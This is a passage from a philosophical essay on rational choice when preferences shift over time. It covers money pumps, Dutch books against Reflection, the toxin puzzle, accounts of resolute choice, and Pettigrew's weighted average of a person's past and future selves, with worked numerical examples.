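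People can even harm themselves in this way when no one profits. Laibson gives the sophisticated consumer a supply of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and a market for exchanging units one for one between days. The consumer knows that tomorrow's self will divide whatever remains two to one in its own favour. If they eat 2.5 today, tomorrow's self will turn the other 3.5 into about 2.33 and 1.17. So they do best to eat 3 today, which leads to 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. The total is still 6, so no merchant has gained, but all three selves would have been better off without the market. By the consumer's evaluation on the first day, the original supply was worth 1.47 and the outcome is worth 1.45. On the second day they have the same amount to eat but less to look forward to, and on the third they have less to eat.

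Foresight can itself cause the loss. In an example by Laibson and Yariv that Selden and Wei retell, a consumer at first cares only about how much they will have in the third period, but their second-period self also wants to spend, especially when wealth is plentiful. With illustrative figures, the second-period self would spend everything if left one unit of wealth, but save everything if left half a unit. Consuming the other half first would not work, because earlier consumption also weakens the later self's wish to save. The sophisticated consumer, who foresees this, therefore does best to give half their wealth away. Competition does not protect this consumer, because their later tastes depend on what they have consumed.

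### Bets against a change of mind

Philosophers have had a parallel debate about beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person is willing to accept one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used one to defend a principle called Reflection, which connects a person's present beliefs with the beliefs they expect to have later. If *P* is the probability a person now assigns, *P*′ the one they will assign later, and H some claim, Reflection requires that

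*P*(H, given that *P*′(H) = *k*) = *k*.

Someone who supposes that tomorrow they will think rain 50% likely should, on that supposition, think it 50% likely now.

Rabinowicz shows how a bookmaker can profit from someone who violates this principle, using figures based on work by the philosopher David Christensen. The person thinks there is a one in five chance that tomorrow they will give H a probability of ½. But supposing that this happens, they now give H a probability of ¾. Today the bookmaker sells them two bets.

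- The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the change of mind happens.
- The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a full refund if the change of mind doesn't happen.

If the change happens, the bookmaker returns tomorrow and pays the person 10 for a promise to pay 20 if H is true. Each bet looks fair to the person when the bookmaker offers it, because ⅕ × 5 = 1, ¾ × 20 = 15 and ½ × 20 = 10.

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
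|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change of mind | −1 | 0 | not offered | −1 |
| Change of mind, H true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Change of mind, H false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |

As with the money pump, the person can avoid the loss by refusing the early bets if the bookmaker then goes away. But suppose the bookmaker will offer the third bet after a change of mind even if the person refuses the first two, and adds a small reward to every bet. By today's probabilities, the third bet loses 5 on average if the change happens, and so 1 on average overall. The person can't do anything today to prevent themselves from taking it tomorrow. Apart from the rewards, the first two bets don't change the average loss, but they make it certain. The person accepts all three, knowing what will happen. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms as saying of a similar case that "Seeing it coming does not help."

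Yet a person can have good reasons to violate Reflection. Suppose they expect that someone may brainwash them into doubting H. That doubt would have nothing to do with the evidence, so it would be foolish to lower their confidence in H today, supposing the brainwashing happens, to match it. They are open to exploitation because they judge their situation correctly. Rabinowicz concludes that one must also ask whether an attitude is well founded, which exploitability does not settle.

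Rabinowicz uses this conclusion to defend circular preferences, but admits that the comparison is open to an objection. The person who violates Reflection expects their judgement to get worse, while an agent with circular preferences expects not to change. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that expects its preferences to shift, so the comparison with changing beliefs fits the potential addict better than it fits the candidate with the three contracts.

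The comparison with brainwashing is still imperfect, because we can use evidence to tell which belief is mistaken, and so blame the brainwashed self for the loss and excuse the earlier one. When preferences shift, there may be nothing comparable to show which ranking is mistaken, or that either is.

### A fault or a disagreement

Christensen also suggested comparing the exploited person with a married couple. A wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about H. If they share their money and either can bet with it, the bookmaker can sell the first two bets to the wife and the third to the husband, and the couple will lose 1 whatever happens. Rabinowicz adds a money pump. The wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, but her husband prefers *z* to *y*. If the couple start with *x*, the wife will pay a trader a little to swap it for *y*, the husband will pay to swap *y* for *z*, and the wife will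 pay to swap *z* for *x*. The couple then have *x* again and less money, although neither spouse has circular preferences.

Two people would do better to agree on what to buy, but it doesn't follow that either of them is irrational. Rabinowicz thinks the same is true of one person at different times. Being able to control one's later choices is useful, and people can get better at it, but someone who lacks this control may still choose rationally at each moment. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, reaches a similar conclusion about George, an agent who is ruined by repeated offers. George would be safe if he could make a plan and keep to it, but Sobel considers his inability to do so a misfortune rather than a fault.

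Defenders of the charge can point out that spouses are two people with separate claims on their shared money, while the agent with the dial is one person with one bank account. It made both payments itself, knowing exactly what would happen, and it will never judge the result worth the money. It is hard to accept that nothing has gone wrong. But one can agree that something has and still deny that the agent was irrational, as one might say of the couple.

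Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that an exploiter can succeed only with an agent that decides about each offer separately. An agent that settled its answers to all the offers in a single decision would be safe, even with circular preferences. A money pump therefore supports the advice that an agent should avoid preferences that expose it to this kind of loss if it will make its decisions one at a time. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that only arguments about bets offered all at once could be valid. Rabinowicz thinks those arguments are the weaker ones, since people can easily consider simultaneous offers together, while decisions about next year are hard to make now and keep to.

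The advice is less useful to an agent whose preferences shift. The candidate could settle all the dean's offers at once without favouring any of their later selves, because those selves all rank the contracts the same way. But if the agent with the dial settles both days' offers today, it will pay 2 for a step up and rule out the step down. The merchant's profit falls from 4 to 2. The result is worth 3 − 2 = 1 by today's preferences but −5 by tomorrow's, which is worse than the −4 from deciding separately. Unity prevents the pointless loss because the agent uses one day's preferences to decide for both days. Most people also cannot follow the advice by simply choosing to have stable preferences.

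Cubitt and Sugden (2001) also question how closely exploitation and irrationality are connected. In *On money pumps*, they define precisely what it means for behaviour to be immune to money pumps. Because an agent could be immune just by refusing every trade, they also require the agent to be fully opportunist, in a sense they define. They prove that behaviour can meet both conditions and still satisfy none of the usual consistency assumptions, so being safe from exploitation doesn't prove that an agent is consistent. They have to add two further conditions to derive those assumptions, or at least an ordering of options and a principle closely related to the independence axiom.

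Fullhart, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that a theory of what to do can lead people who follow it to avoidable results that are bad by the theory's own aims, and still be consistent, give guidance and serve as a standard for criticism. If so, a theory that tells people to act on their present preferences doesn't fail merely because the agent with the dial loses 4 by following it.

To show that this agent is irrational, a critic would have to find a single standpoint from which the agent can be faulted for the loss. Neither day's evaluation is enough by itself. Today's self ends with −4 but would have had −5 if it had refused, and the same is true of tomorrow's self. Each did the best it could and is worse off only because of what the other did. The critic might say that the person also has a lasting standpoint, made up of whatever both selves want, from which the 4 bought nothing. But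 each payment bought something that one of the selves cared about, so the critic would need an argument that the lasting standpoint has authority over both. A defender would need to prove that no such standpoint exists, or that it has no authority. The comparison with the couple cannot prove this, because it assumes that one person at two times is no more unified than two people.

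## Whether it can be rational to follow a plan one no longer prefers

If an agent's preferences shift and it has not bound itself, it can often carry out its original plan only by acting against its later preference. Suppose a potential addict planned to start and then stop. By the second node, they have already had the first trial, and they value stopping at 4 and continuing at 7. The plan gave them a good reason to start, but they have already had the benefit of starting.

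Bales and Handfield (2021) illustrate the same difficulty with the Cookie Monster, who has resolved to resist a cookie. Eating it looks rational given what he now believes and wants, but irrational given his resolution, which he made to help him resist this temptation.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which a person gains from planning to do something but not from doing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive in the morning, and they can keep it even if they don't drink the toxin. They may not arrange side bets or hire a hypnotist.

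Suppose the $1 million is worth 100 and the day of illness lowers that by 5. Most people would gladly accept both, since 95 is far better than 0. But by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking makes things worse by 5 in both cases. Anyone who sees this at midnight expects not to drink, and it is hard to intend something one is confident one won't do. So they get 0, while someone able to drink as planned gets 95.

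This person's preferences are the same at midnight and in the afternoon. They like getting the money without the illness best, then getting both, then getting neither. The puzzle therefore isolates one reason for abandoning a plan, that the person already has the benefit of making it. The potential addict has a further reason, because they no longer want what they planned for.

### Six accounts of resoluteness

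Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature. The table applies each of them to the potential addict.

| How the plan works | At the second node | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts against its preference | prefers to continue, but stops | *a* |
| The agent revises its preferences | prefers to stop | *a* |
| The agent loses the ability to deviate | cannot continue | *a* |
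| The agent has a second-order preference for steadfastness | craves the drug, but stops out of a wish to be steadfast | *a* |
| The agent cares about the plan as part of the outcome | stops if keeping to the plan is worth more than 3 | *a* or *b* |
| The agent keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart | prefers to depart, and continues | *b* |

The most literal kind of resoluteness is acting against one's preference. Gustafsson objects that an agent's ranking of outcomes should already include everything it cares about, so if the addict still prefers to continue, nothing could make stopping sensible. One might reply that stopping as planned is better than never having made the plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to make the plan, but at the second node the alternative to stopping is continuing, which the person prefers. The objection is stronger when preferences shift, because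 the addict has lost the wants that made the plan attractive, while an agent with circular preferences still has them.

If adopting the plan changes the addict's preferences, the addict reaches the second node wanting to stop. Gustafsson thinks this cannot help someone defend circular preferences, because having to replace them suggests that something was wrong with them. That objection doesn't apply to the potential addict, who at the start would rather avoid the later ranking than defend it. But Gustafsson also points out that changing one's later preferences is an extra option, which belongs in the tree if the agent has it. Hammond's tree doesn't contain it, because anyone who starts will come to prefer *b*. Like cutting off the supply, the option could also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

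The same problem affects the idea that a plan removes the ability to deviate. For Ulysses, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast is a different option from sailing past them untied. Gustafsson also doubts that a decision alone can remove an ability, since people who will keep to a plan still seem able to break it. This objection is equally strong whether or not preferences shift.

A second-order preference is a preference about one's other preferences. The addict might crave the drug but want even more to be someone who keeps their resolutions. Gustafsson replies that this wish belongs in the person's overall ranking along with the craving. If that ranking favours stopping, the person prefers to stop. If it still favours continuing, they can stop only by acting against their preference. When preferences shift, the craving may also weaken the wish to keep resolutions.

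An agent may instead value keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. If the addict places value *s* on having kept to the plan, stopping is worth 4 + *s*, so they stop if *s* is more than 3. Gustafsson calls such a preference irrational on the grounds that merely having made a plan is no reason to follow it. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that plans to keep A must refuse to swap it for C at the last offer, even though it prefers C to A at that point and already did when it made the plan.

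This last part of the argument fails for the addict, who at the start assigned a value of 10 to stopping and 0 to continuing. They might care about the plan because it reflects what they wanted before the drug changed them, rather than just because they made it. Gustafsson could still answer that a desire the addict has lost gives them no more reason to act than a plan they no longer like.

Under the remaining account, an agent keeps to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart. This would help the addict only if the drug had left them unable to rank stopping against continuing. Even then, Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan that one doesn't prefer to the alternative. By this reasoning, Abraham may rationally turn back at the foot of the mountain, even though doing so makes his decision to set out look foolish.

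### Judging ways of deliberating by their results

Gauthier and McClennen defend acting against one's preference by evaluating whole ways of deliberating instead of single acts. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes Gauthier's condition for keeping a commitment. A person may rationally commit to an act they expect to be worse than some alternative when the time comes, and then consider only what fits the commitment. But they must expect their life to go better than if they had made no commitment.

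Thoma explains the idea in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* with an example from David Hume. Two farmers would both gain from helping each other with the harvest. A's field ripens first, so B must help before A does. Once A's crop is in, A would do better not to return the favour. B foresees this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone. But suppose A keeps an assurance whenever keeping it leaves A better off than never having given it. A would then keep an assurance to return the favour, because A prefers mutual help to harvesting alone. B can therefore trust A, and both gain.

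Drinking the toxin also passes, because 95 is better than 0. Gauthier and McClennen accept that someone who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people who find this completely counterintuitive count it against the theory.

Verbeek uses the puzzle to show what the argument assumes. The billionaire rewards resoluteness, so a critic can compare the argument to believing something because the belief is profitable. Gauthier replies that belief and action differ. A person can see that a badly supported belief would improve their life, but while acting they can't see that an act will improve their life and still think that reasoning aimed at success counts against it. Verbeek thinks Gauthier has compared the wrong things, because belief aims at truth as action aims at success. A person also can't recognise that a belief is true while thinking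 that reasoning aimed at truth counts against it.

Thoma's objection applies only to shifting preferences. The farmers rank the outcomes the same way throughout, so one can ask which way of deliberating serves them best. The person who plans to watch one television episode during a coffee break ranks the outcomes differently once the first episode ends. Before the break, the best strategy is one that makes them stop after that episode. If strategies are judged by present preferences, this one is no longer best when the viewer has to apply it, because they would then do better with a strategy that lets them watch a second episode.

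Gauthier's test gives a different result, because even the tempted viewer prefers one episode to none. For the potential addict, the result depends, as with McClennen's test, on how they then rank never having started. But passing the test shows only that stopping is better than having had no plan, not that stopping is the best strategy by the later ranking.

Gauthier later suggested relying on one's preferences about similar future choices, which he called vanishing point preferences. Even while tempted, the viewer may want to watch only one episode tomorrow. Suppose there are ten coffee breaks, including today's, and the tempted viewer values a second episode at 2 today and at −3 on each of the other nine days. Always giving in is worth 2 − 27 = −25, while always resisting is worth 0. But giving in only today is worth 2, and tomorrow the viewer will have the same reason to make an exception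 for that day.

Gauthier's proposal therefore works only if the viewer must treat similar occasions alike. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people serve their own aims, doesn't require this. Pointing out that people who never make exceptions do better in life doesn't help, because the tempted viewer would then prefer a strategy that makes just one exception.

Thoma also rejects McClennen's appeal to cooperation between an agent's selves. If the later self is a separate agent, it never agreed to the plan, like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has finished the harvest uninvited and expects help in return. If both selves are the same agent, that agent has changed its mind, and following the plan would be as pointless as forcing help on a farmer who was owed it but no longer wants it. The comparison with cooperation would work only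 if the later self regarded the earlier resolution as its own while the earlier preferences still counted separately, and Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

### How a plan might change the preference

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) questions whether a person's ranking of options at the moment of action always determines what is instrumentally rational. He gives the example of someone who likes wine but wants to work after dinner, and so has a policy of drinking only one glass. At dinner they briefly value a second glass more than stopping at one, though just for tonight. Bratman thinks that attitudes represent where a person stands largely because they organise the person's thought and action over time. The policy does this, unlike the wish for a second glass, so it may have the stronger claim to determine what is rational.

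He doesn't want this to become "policy worship" and accepts that a present ranking normally overrides an earlier policy. The argument also gives little help to the potential addict, whose new preference may last for decades and shape their life as thoroughly as the old one did.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman says that his earlier attempts to give the resolution priority cover too few cases. He adds the aim of governing one's own life over time. Someone with this aim has a present reason to keep to a resolution, and that reason may be strong enough to change what they now prefer. Suppose the addict values continuing at 7 and, without this aim, would value stopping at 4. If the aim adds 4 to the value of stopping, the addict values stopping at 8 and stops willingly. If it would add only 2, the addict would still prefer to continue. The aim would then give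 no reason to stop, because it applies only when the person's overall outlook, including the aim itself, supports keeping to the plan.

This is close to caring about the plan as part of the outcome, so Gustafsson's question of why anyone should care applies here too. Bratman agrees that a mere liking for consistency would be a poor answer. He compares a person's planned activity over time with two people carrying out a shared plan. In both cases, the intentions refer to each other and fit together. He thinks governing one's own life in this way is worth wanting. It also gives someone who cannot rank two options a reason not to keep switching between them, and Gustafsson thought such a reason was missing.

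Bratman does not think that this aim supports drinking the toxin. On his view, a person who plans also considers how they will look back on following the plan, and they would regret drinking the toxin but be glad to have resisted the extra wine. This distinction works well for passing temptations, but an addict whose new preferences last may regret having stopped, which would make their case more like the toxin puzzle than the wine.

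### Resolutions made to withstand a shift

Another defence starts from the purpose of resolutions. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary desires they expect to have. Someone who decides to work this evening, knowing that other things will then tempt them, has made a resolution. They may be weak-willed if they abandon it because of the kind of desire they meant it to defeat, whereas someone who changes restaurants because of a new desire is merely fickle.

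Holton says that abandoning a resolution is weakness of will only when the revision is unreasonable. Suppose someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than they expected. It would be stubborn to persist. A potential addict may have a better reason for resolving not to take a drug, and if they made the resolution because they expected a craving, they learn nothing new when it comes.

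Temptation often changes people's judgement of what is best as well as their desires. According to an abstract in Holton's *Bibliography*, *Rational Resolve* (2004) argues that it can be rational not to reconsider either what to do or what is best. The person would judge that giving in was best if they reopened the question. Because they don't, they resist without acting against any judgement they have actually made.

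Holton thinks people stick to plans they no longer prefer through willpower, a faculty separate from their desires and intentions. One piece of evidence is that maintaining a resolution takes effort. People who control their emotions or attention against their inclinations show raised blood pressure and a faster pulse. Holton argues that if people were simply acting on a stronger desire to be resolute, it wouldn't feel like this kind of struggle, and the desire would have to be almost a fetish.

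Not reconsidering helps only before a person has formed the new ranking, and Hammond's addict already has it at the second node. Bratman likewise objects that people often do reconsider and still need a reason to resist. Holton describes a resolution as an intention protected from changes of judgement by a second-order intention, but *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that temptation can undermine the second-order intention just as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that even independent reasons for the second-order intention will not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

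Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that making a resolution creates a new reason to act, much as making a promise does. This could explain why someone should resist temptation even after their preferences and judgement have changed. The standard objection is that people could then make any act rational just by resolving to do it. Sun thinks the comparison with promises can answer this, but it raises another difficulty. The person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, and since a resolution is made to oneself, the addict at the second node might be able to release themselves.

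### Whether present preferences are the only standard

Gustafsson and the defenders of acting against preference disagree about what Thoma calls preference-based instrumental rationality, the view that an agent chooses well by its own aims exactly when it chooses well by its present preferences over outcomes. If this view is right, the sophisticated person chooses correctly at both nodes, and a resolute person who still prefers to continue is irrational to stop. If it is wrong, someone can do exactly what they prefer and still choose badly by their own aims.

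Some arguments on both sides rest on an assumed answer to this question. Gustafsson, in objecting to acting against preference, treats the present ranking as a complete account of what the agent cares about. Those who argue that resolute people do better assume that, once preferences have shifted, the earlier ranking is the right measure of doing better.

The toxin puzzle supports Gustafsson's side without that assumption, at least for anyone who sees no point in drinking after the money has arrived. So does the case of the farmer who no longer wants help. Both cases suggest that merely having once had a plan or a want gives one no reason to act on it now. But they don't show that present preferences are the only standard, because in both cases the agent has no other aim that favours keeping to the plan.

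The best argument for the other side is that preferences can be mistaken by the agent's own standards. Thoma notes that people usually explain a preference by what they want from the outcomes. The viewer prefers one episode because they care more about finishing their work than about watching television. During the break they may forget how much the work matters to them. Their original preference returns after the second episode, which suggests that their underlying aims never changed. The later preference can also be the more accurate one. Thoma borrows the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, but asks for one during labour.

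Thoma argues that Gauthier and McClennen gain little even if preferences are not the standard for rational choice. If the viewer's underlying aims shift too, so does the best strategy, and the earlier problem returns. If those aims stay the same and favour stopping, giving in is a mistake because it goes against the viewer's present aims, and we don't need a theory of resoluteness to explain that.

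There is an exception when a person's aims leave open which of two rankings they should have. Suppose the viewer's concern for work and liking for television permit them to rank either one episode or two first. If they expect to switch rankings, they may watch nothing, although both rankings place one episode above none. Keeping to one permissible ranking avoids this loss and never requires them to act against their underlying aims.

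For the potential addict, much depends on whether the drug has changed their underlying aims. If they still care about their health as much as before and the craving only obscures this, they have a reason to stop whether or not they had planned to. If their aims have changed too, the main consideration in favour of stopping is an earlier judgement they no longer share.

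## Whose evaluation should judge the whole sequence

At the bottom of the ten-step ladder, the naive climber values finishing on step 10 at −84.64. Once it reaches step 10, it values being there at −0.64 and being on step 0 at −116.64. The climb was very bad by the first evaluation, but far better than staying at the bottom by the last. Anyone who calls the outcome bad because the agent would have rejected it at the start is giving the first evaluation authority over the others. The same is true of anyone who calls addiction the worst outcome for a person who has come to prefer it.

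### The first, the current and the last evaluation

One reason to favour the first evaluation is that the agent has it while every outcome is still open. But which evaluation comes first depends on where the tree is drawn to start. Suppose the ladder has five more steps below step 0, and the agent began at the lowest of them. Its ideal height there was −4.2, and it valued finishing on step 1 at −27.04. The evaluation on step 0 would be one of the shifted ones, and the plan to stop on step 1 would already depart from an earlier plan.

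People have no obvious starting point either, unless one goes back to childhood. Pettigrew raises a related worry that resolute choice would require people to follow a plan for their whole life as soon as they could make one, and never act on a new preference.

Standard decision theory judges each choice by the agent's evaluation at the time of choosing, which fits Hedden's view that rationality imposes no requirements across time. It therefore judges each of the climber's steps separately but not the climb as a whole.

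The self that has to live with the outcome makes the last evaluation. On the ladder, however, the agent can't use this evaluation to decide where to stop, because the self that stops at each step gives that step the same score, −0.64.

In other cases, the agent's last evaluation counts against whichever option she chose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would end up wishing she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

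Another of Pettigrew's examples shows that being glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor guide to whether to make it. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, the child will not have this risk. If she did not wait, she would love the child she had and prefer them to any other she might have had. Her later self would therefore approve of not waiting, yet few people would think this a good reason to conceive now.

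### Higher-order and idealised evaluations

Perhaps an agent should ask which evaluation it would most like to have. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, his preferences will move towards hers. His wish seems to favour spending time with her.

Pettigrew objects to relying on such wishes because they often change along with the preferences they concern. Someone who is happy to prefer a childless life may, after adopting, be just as happy to prefer being a parent, and appealing to wishes about those wishes only repeats the problem. He also questions why the higher-order wish should take priority. A person who watches reality television and wishes they enjoyed Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to love Handel or by giving up the wish.

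Another possibility is to idealise the preferences. Voorhoeve describes a proposal by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who equates people's welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences they would have for themselves after ideal deliberation, which is calm, informed by all the relevant facts, and free of reasoning errors. This would correct many bad choices, but it doesn't help the climber. The agents on steps 0 and 10 know the same facts about the ladder and reason equally well, so they still disagree after idealisation.

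An agent's earlier and later selves would have to agree only if there were one correct set of values to discover. A shift in what someone wants would then reflect a change in their beliefs about what is valuable. Some people talk this way, such as new parents who say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. But Pettigrew finds it implausible that all changes in values are like this.

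### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew proposes to treat a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The person should choose by a weighted average of the members' values. Leaving uncertainty aside, the value of an outcome *x* is

*V*(*x*) = α₁*u*₁(*x*) + α₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + α*ₙu*ₙ(*x*),

where *u*ᵢ is the evaluation of self *i*, and the weights α are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the person averages these values using their current probabilities.

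The selves' beliefs don't need averaging the way their preferences do. Pettigrew argues that all members of a group want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the person choosing for the group relies on his or her own well-founded beliefs. They could complain if that person relied only on his or her own preferences.

A weighted average also balances two concerns. People want to obtain what they value now, but they should also be able to escape their present values, or they could never outgrow a narrow outlook. Pettigrew thinks that scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment neglects the first concern. His example is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. Police work would change her values, and it would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work would suit her present ones. Scoring each moment this way would require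 her to join the police, however much she had to change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one would give it up so easily.

The idea that a choice should serve a whole life predates Pettigrew's formula. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires. Pettigrew's formula makes this coordination explicit, but its result depends heavily on which selves it includes.

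On the ladder, one could average all eleven evaluations the agent might have, or only those it will have had by the time it stops. If the agent stops at step 1, the second method averages its evaluations on steps 0 and 1, which are −0.04 and −0.64, to get −0.34.

| Where the agent stops | Average of all eleven evaluations | Average of the evaluations it will have had |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −43.64 | −0.64 |
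| 1 | −33.04 | −0.34 |
| 2 | −24.44 | −0.71 |
| 6 | −10.04 | −8.84 |
| 10 | −27.64 | −27.64 |

Step 6 is best by the first method and step 1 by the second.

### When a choice decides which selves will exist

The two methods disagree because the agent's choices determine which later selves will exist. Step 6 looks best in the first column partly because the selves on steps 7 to 10 would want the agent to climb high. If the agent stops on step 6, those four selves will never exist, and if it stops on step 1, no self will ever hold nine of the eleven evaluations.

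It seems odd to disappoint actual selves to please merely possible ones. In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them. Pettigrew's formula likewise includes only the selves that exist if the outcome in question comes about, so with equal weights it favours step 1.

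Leaving out possible selves lets an agent improve its average by creating selves that are easy to please. Suppose a pill on step 0 would make the agent perfectly content there, so that its new self valued step 0 at 0. The current self still values it at −0.64, so the average is −0.32, slightly better than the −0.34 for climbing to step 1. With equal weights, the agent should therefore take the pill instead of going where it wanted to go. Giving the current self more than about 52% of the weight avoids this result, because climbing to step 1 then scores better than taking the pill.

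### How much weight each self should get

Pettigrew allows many ways of setting the weights but argues that some are more reasonable than others. One question is whether past selves should count at all. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to decide what to do based partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew disagrees, and compares a person's past selves to a relative who has died. In Pettigrew's example, Roshni's late grandmother worked long hours to pay for the schooling of Roshni's mother, and gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother wanted her to go to university. If Roshni is almost evenly split on whether to go, it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish decide.

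Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost this ambition and became committed to particle physics. She has a university place only because of the work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. Pettigrew thinks that if friends now invite her to join a band, she may reasonably give those selves' wishes some weight.

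One might object that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine gave up hers. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. That reply depends on treating the selves as members of a group, and someone who thinks Blandine simply changed her mind would deny that they are.

The ladder gives another reason to count past selves. Suppose the agent reaches step 1 and ignores its step 0 self. Stopping there is worth −0.64, because only the current self counts. Climbing to step 2 and stopping is worth −0.34, the average for the current self and the next one, and climbing to step 3 is worth −0.71. The agent again wants to climb exactly one more step, as it did before it began averaging. If it still counts its step 0 self, stopping on step 1 is worth −0.34 and climbing to step 2 is worth −0.71, so it stops.

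An agent is generally dynamically consistent if the weight it gives each self in each complete history doesn't depend on which self is deciding, because it then has a single ranking of complete histories. But Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that Pettigrew would give more weight to selves that resemble the current one, drawing on Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, which consists of links such as shared memories and values. Weights based on resemblance are not fixed, because they change as the person does.

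On the ladder, this can bring the inconsistency back. Suppose the deciding self gets weight *w*, and the other selves that will have existed share the rest equally. At step 0, the agent plans to climb to step 1 and stop. Once there, it judges continuing to step 2 better if *w* is above 62.5%. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has objected to Parfit's defence of caring less about the more distant future, and Pettigrew answers a version of this objection by arguing that being open to exploitation does not make someone irrational. As the two-day dial showed, this reply is defensible when preferences really shift, but it also means that Pettigrew's approach doesn't guarantee stability.

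### Putting the selves on one scale

A weighted average requires comparing the potential addict's two columns of numbers, despite the warning against doing so that came with them. If the numbers are taken at face value, equal weights give (10 + 4)/2 = 7 for *a* (trying the drug and then stopping) and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 for *b* (addiction). Only the self at the start would ever exist under *c*, so *c* is worth 6, and *a* is best. But if each unit in the later column were worth four in the earlier one, *a* would be worth 13 and *b* 14, and the average would favour addiction. Hammond's rankings don't determine which scale is right.

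Pettigrew uses gambles to measure how strongly a single self wants things, as Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5. Comparing how strongly two selves want things requires some further link between their scales.

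Randell also doubts that gambles measure some of the most important choices correctly. The method assumes that a chance of an outcome matters only because of the outcome itself. But mountaineers value climbing partly because it is risky, and a safe version would not give them the same experience. Randell thinks becoming a teacher can be similar, because new teachers risk growing cynical about their students and can take pride in having faced that risk and still helped them.

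Pettigrew acknowledges that his averages can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. To fix this, he proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. This is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what their later selves will care about.

### Telling growth from corruption

So far, a self's weight has depended on whether it exists, how much it resembles the current one and what it has sacrificed. None of these shows whether its values are good. It would be natural to give more weight to a later self whose values come from growth, and less to one whose values a drug has corrupted. But it is hard to tell the two apart without simply siding with the earlier or the later self.

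The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why it is difficult to judge the sequence beforehand. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way, as when they first taste durian. It is personally transformative if it changes a core part of who they are, such as their values. Having a child can be both. Before it happens, a person can't judge what it will be like, and they don't know whether to evaluate it by their present or their future values.

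In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book of the same name, Bykvist (2015) summarises Paul's view that it is rational to become a parent, a soldier or even a vampire only if one values discovering what that life is like, whether the experiences turn out good or bad. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) say in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* that Paul's conclusion that such choices cannot be rational depends on assuming what she sees as a cultural paradigm for rational decisions. Pettigrew thinks standard theory can handle the first problem if people use testimony and statistics to estimate how likely they are to end up with various values.

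Paul's proposal may explain how someone can rationally choose a new life, but it doesn't distinguish growth from corruption, since becoming addicted also reveals what addiction is like, and a person could value finding that out.

Agnes Callard gives the later self a better claim in *Aspiration* (2018). She describes people who work to acquire a value that they don't yet fully have. A student might take a music class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She can't yet say what makes it worth the effort, but she expects to understand this better later, so she already treats her later self as the better judge. The potential addict, by contrast, meant to try the drug and stop, and never looked to their later, addicted self for guidance. Still, someone can also aspire to the values of a cult, so aspiring to a value doesn't prove that it is worth having.

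One possible test is whether the new preference survives full information. At the second node, the potential addict already knows about withdrawal and ill health, and still prefers *b*. Someone who has come to love music by listening will also keep loving it, whatever facts they learn. Both shifts pass, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Arneson's requirement of a calm mood might exclude the addict's craving, but the exclusion would then depend on calm rather than information, and an addict who has just had a dose may be calm.

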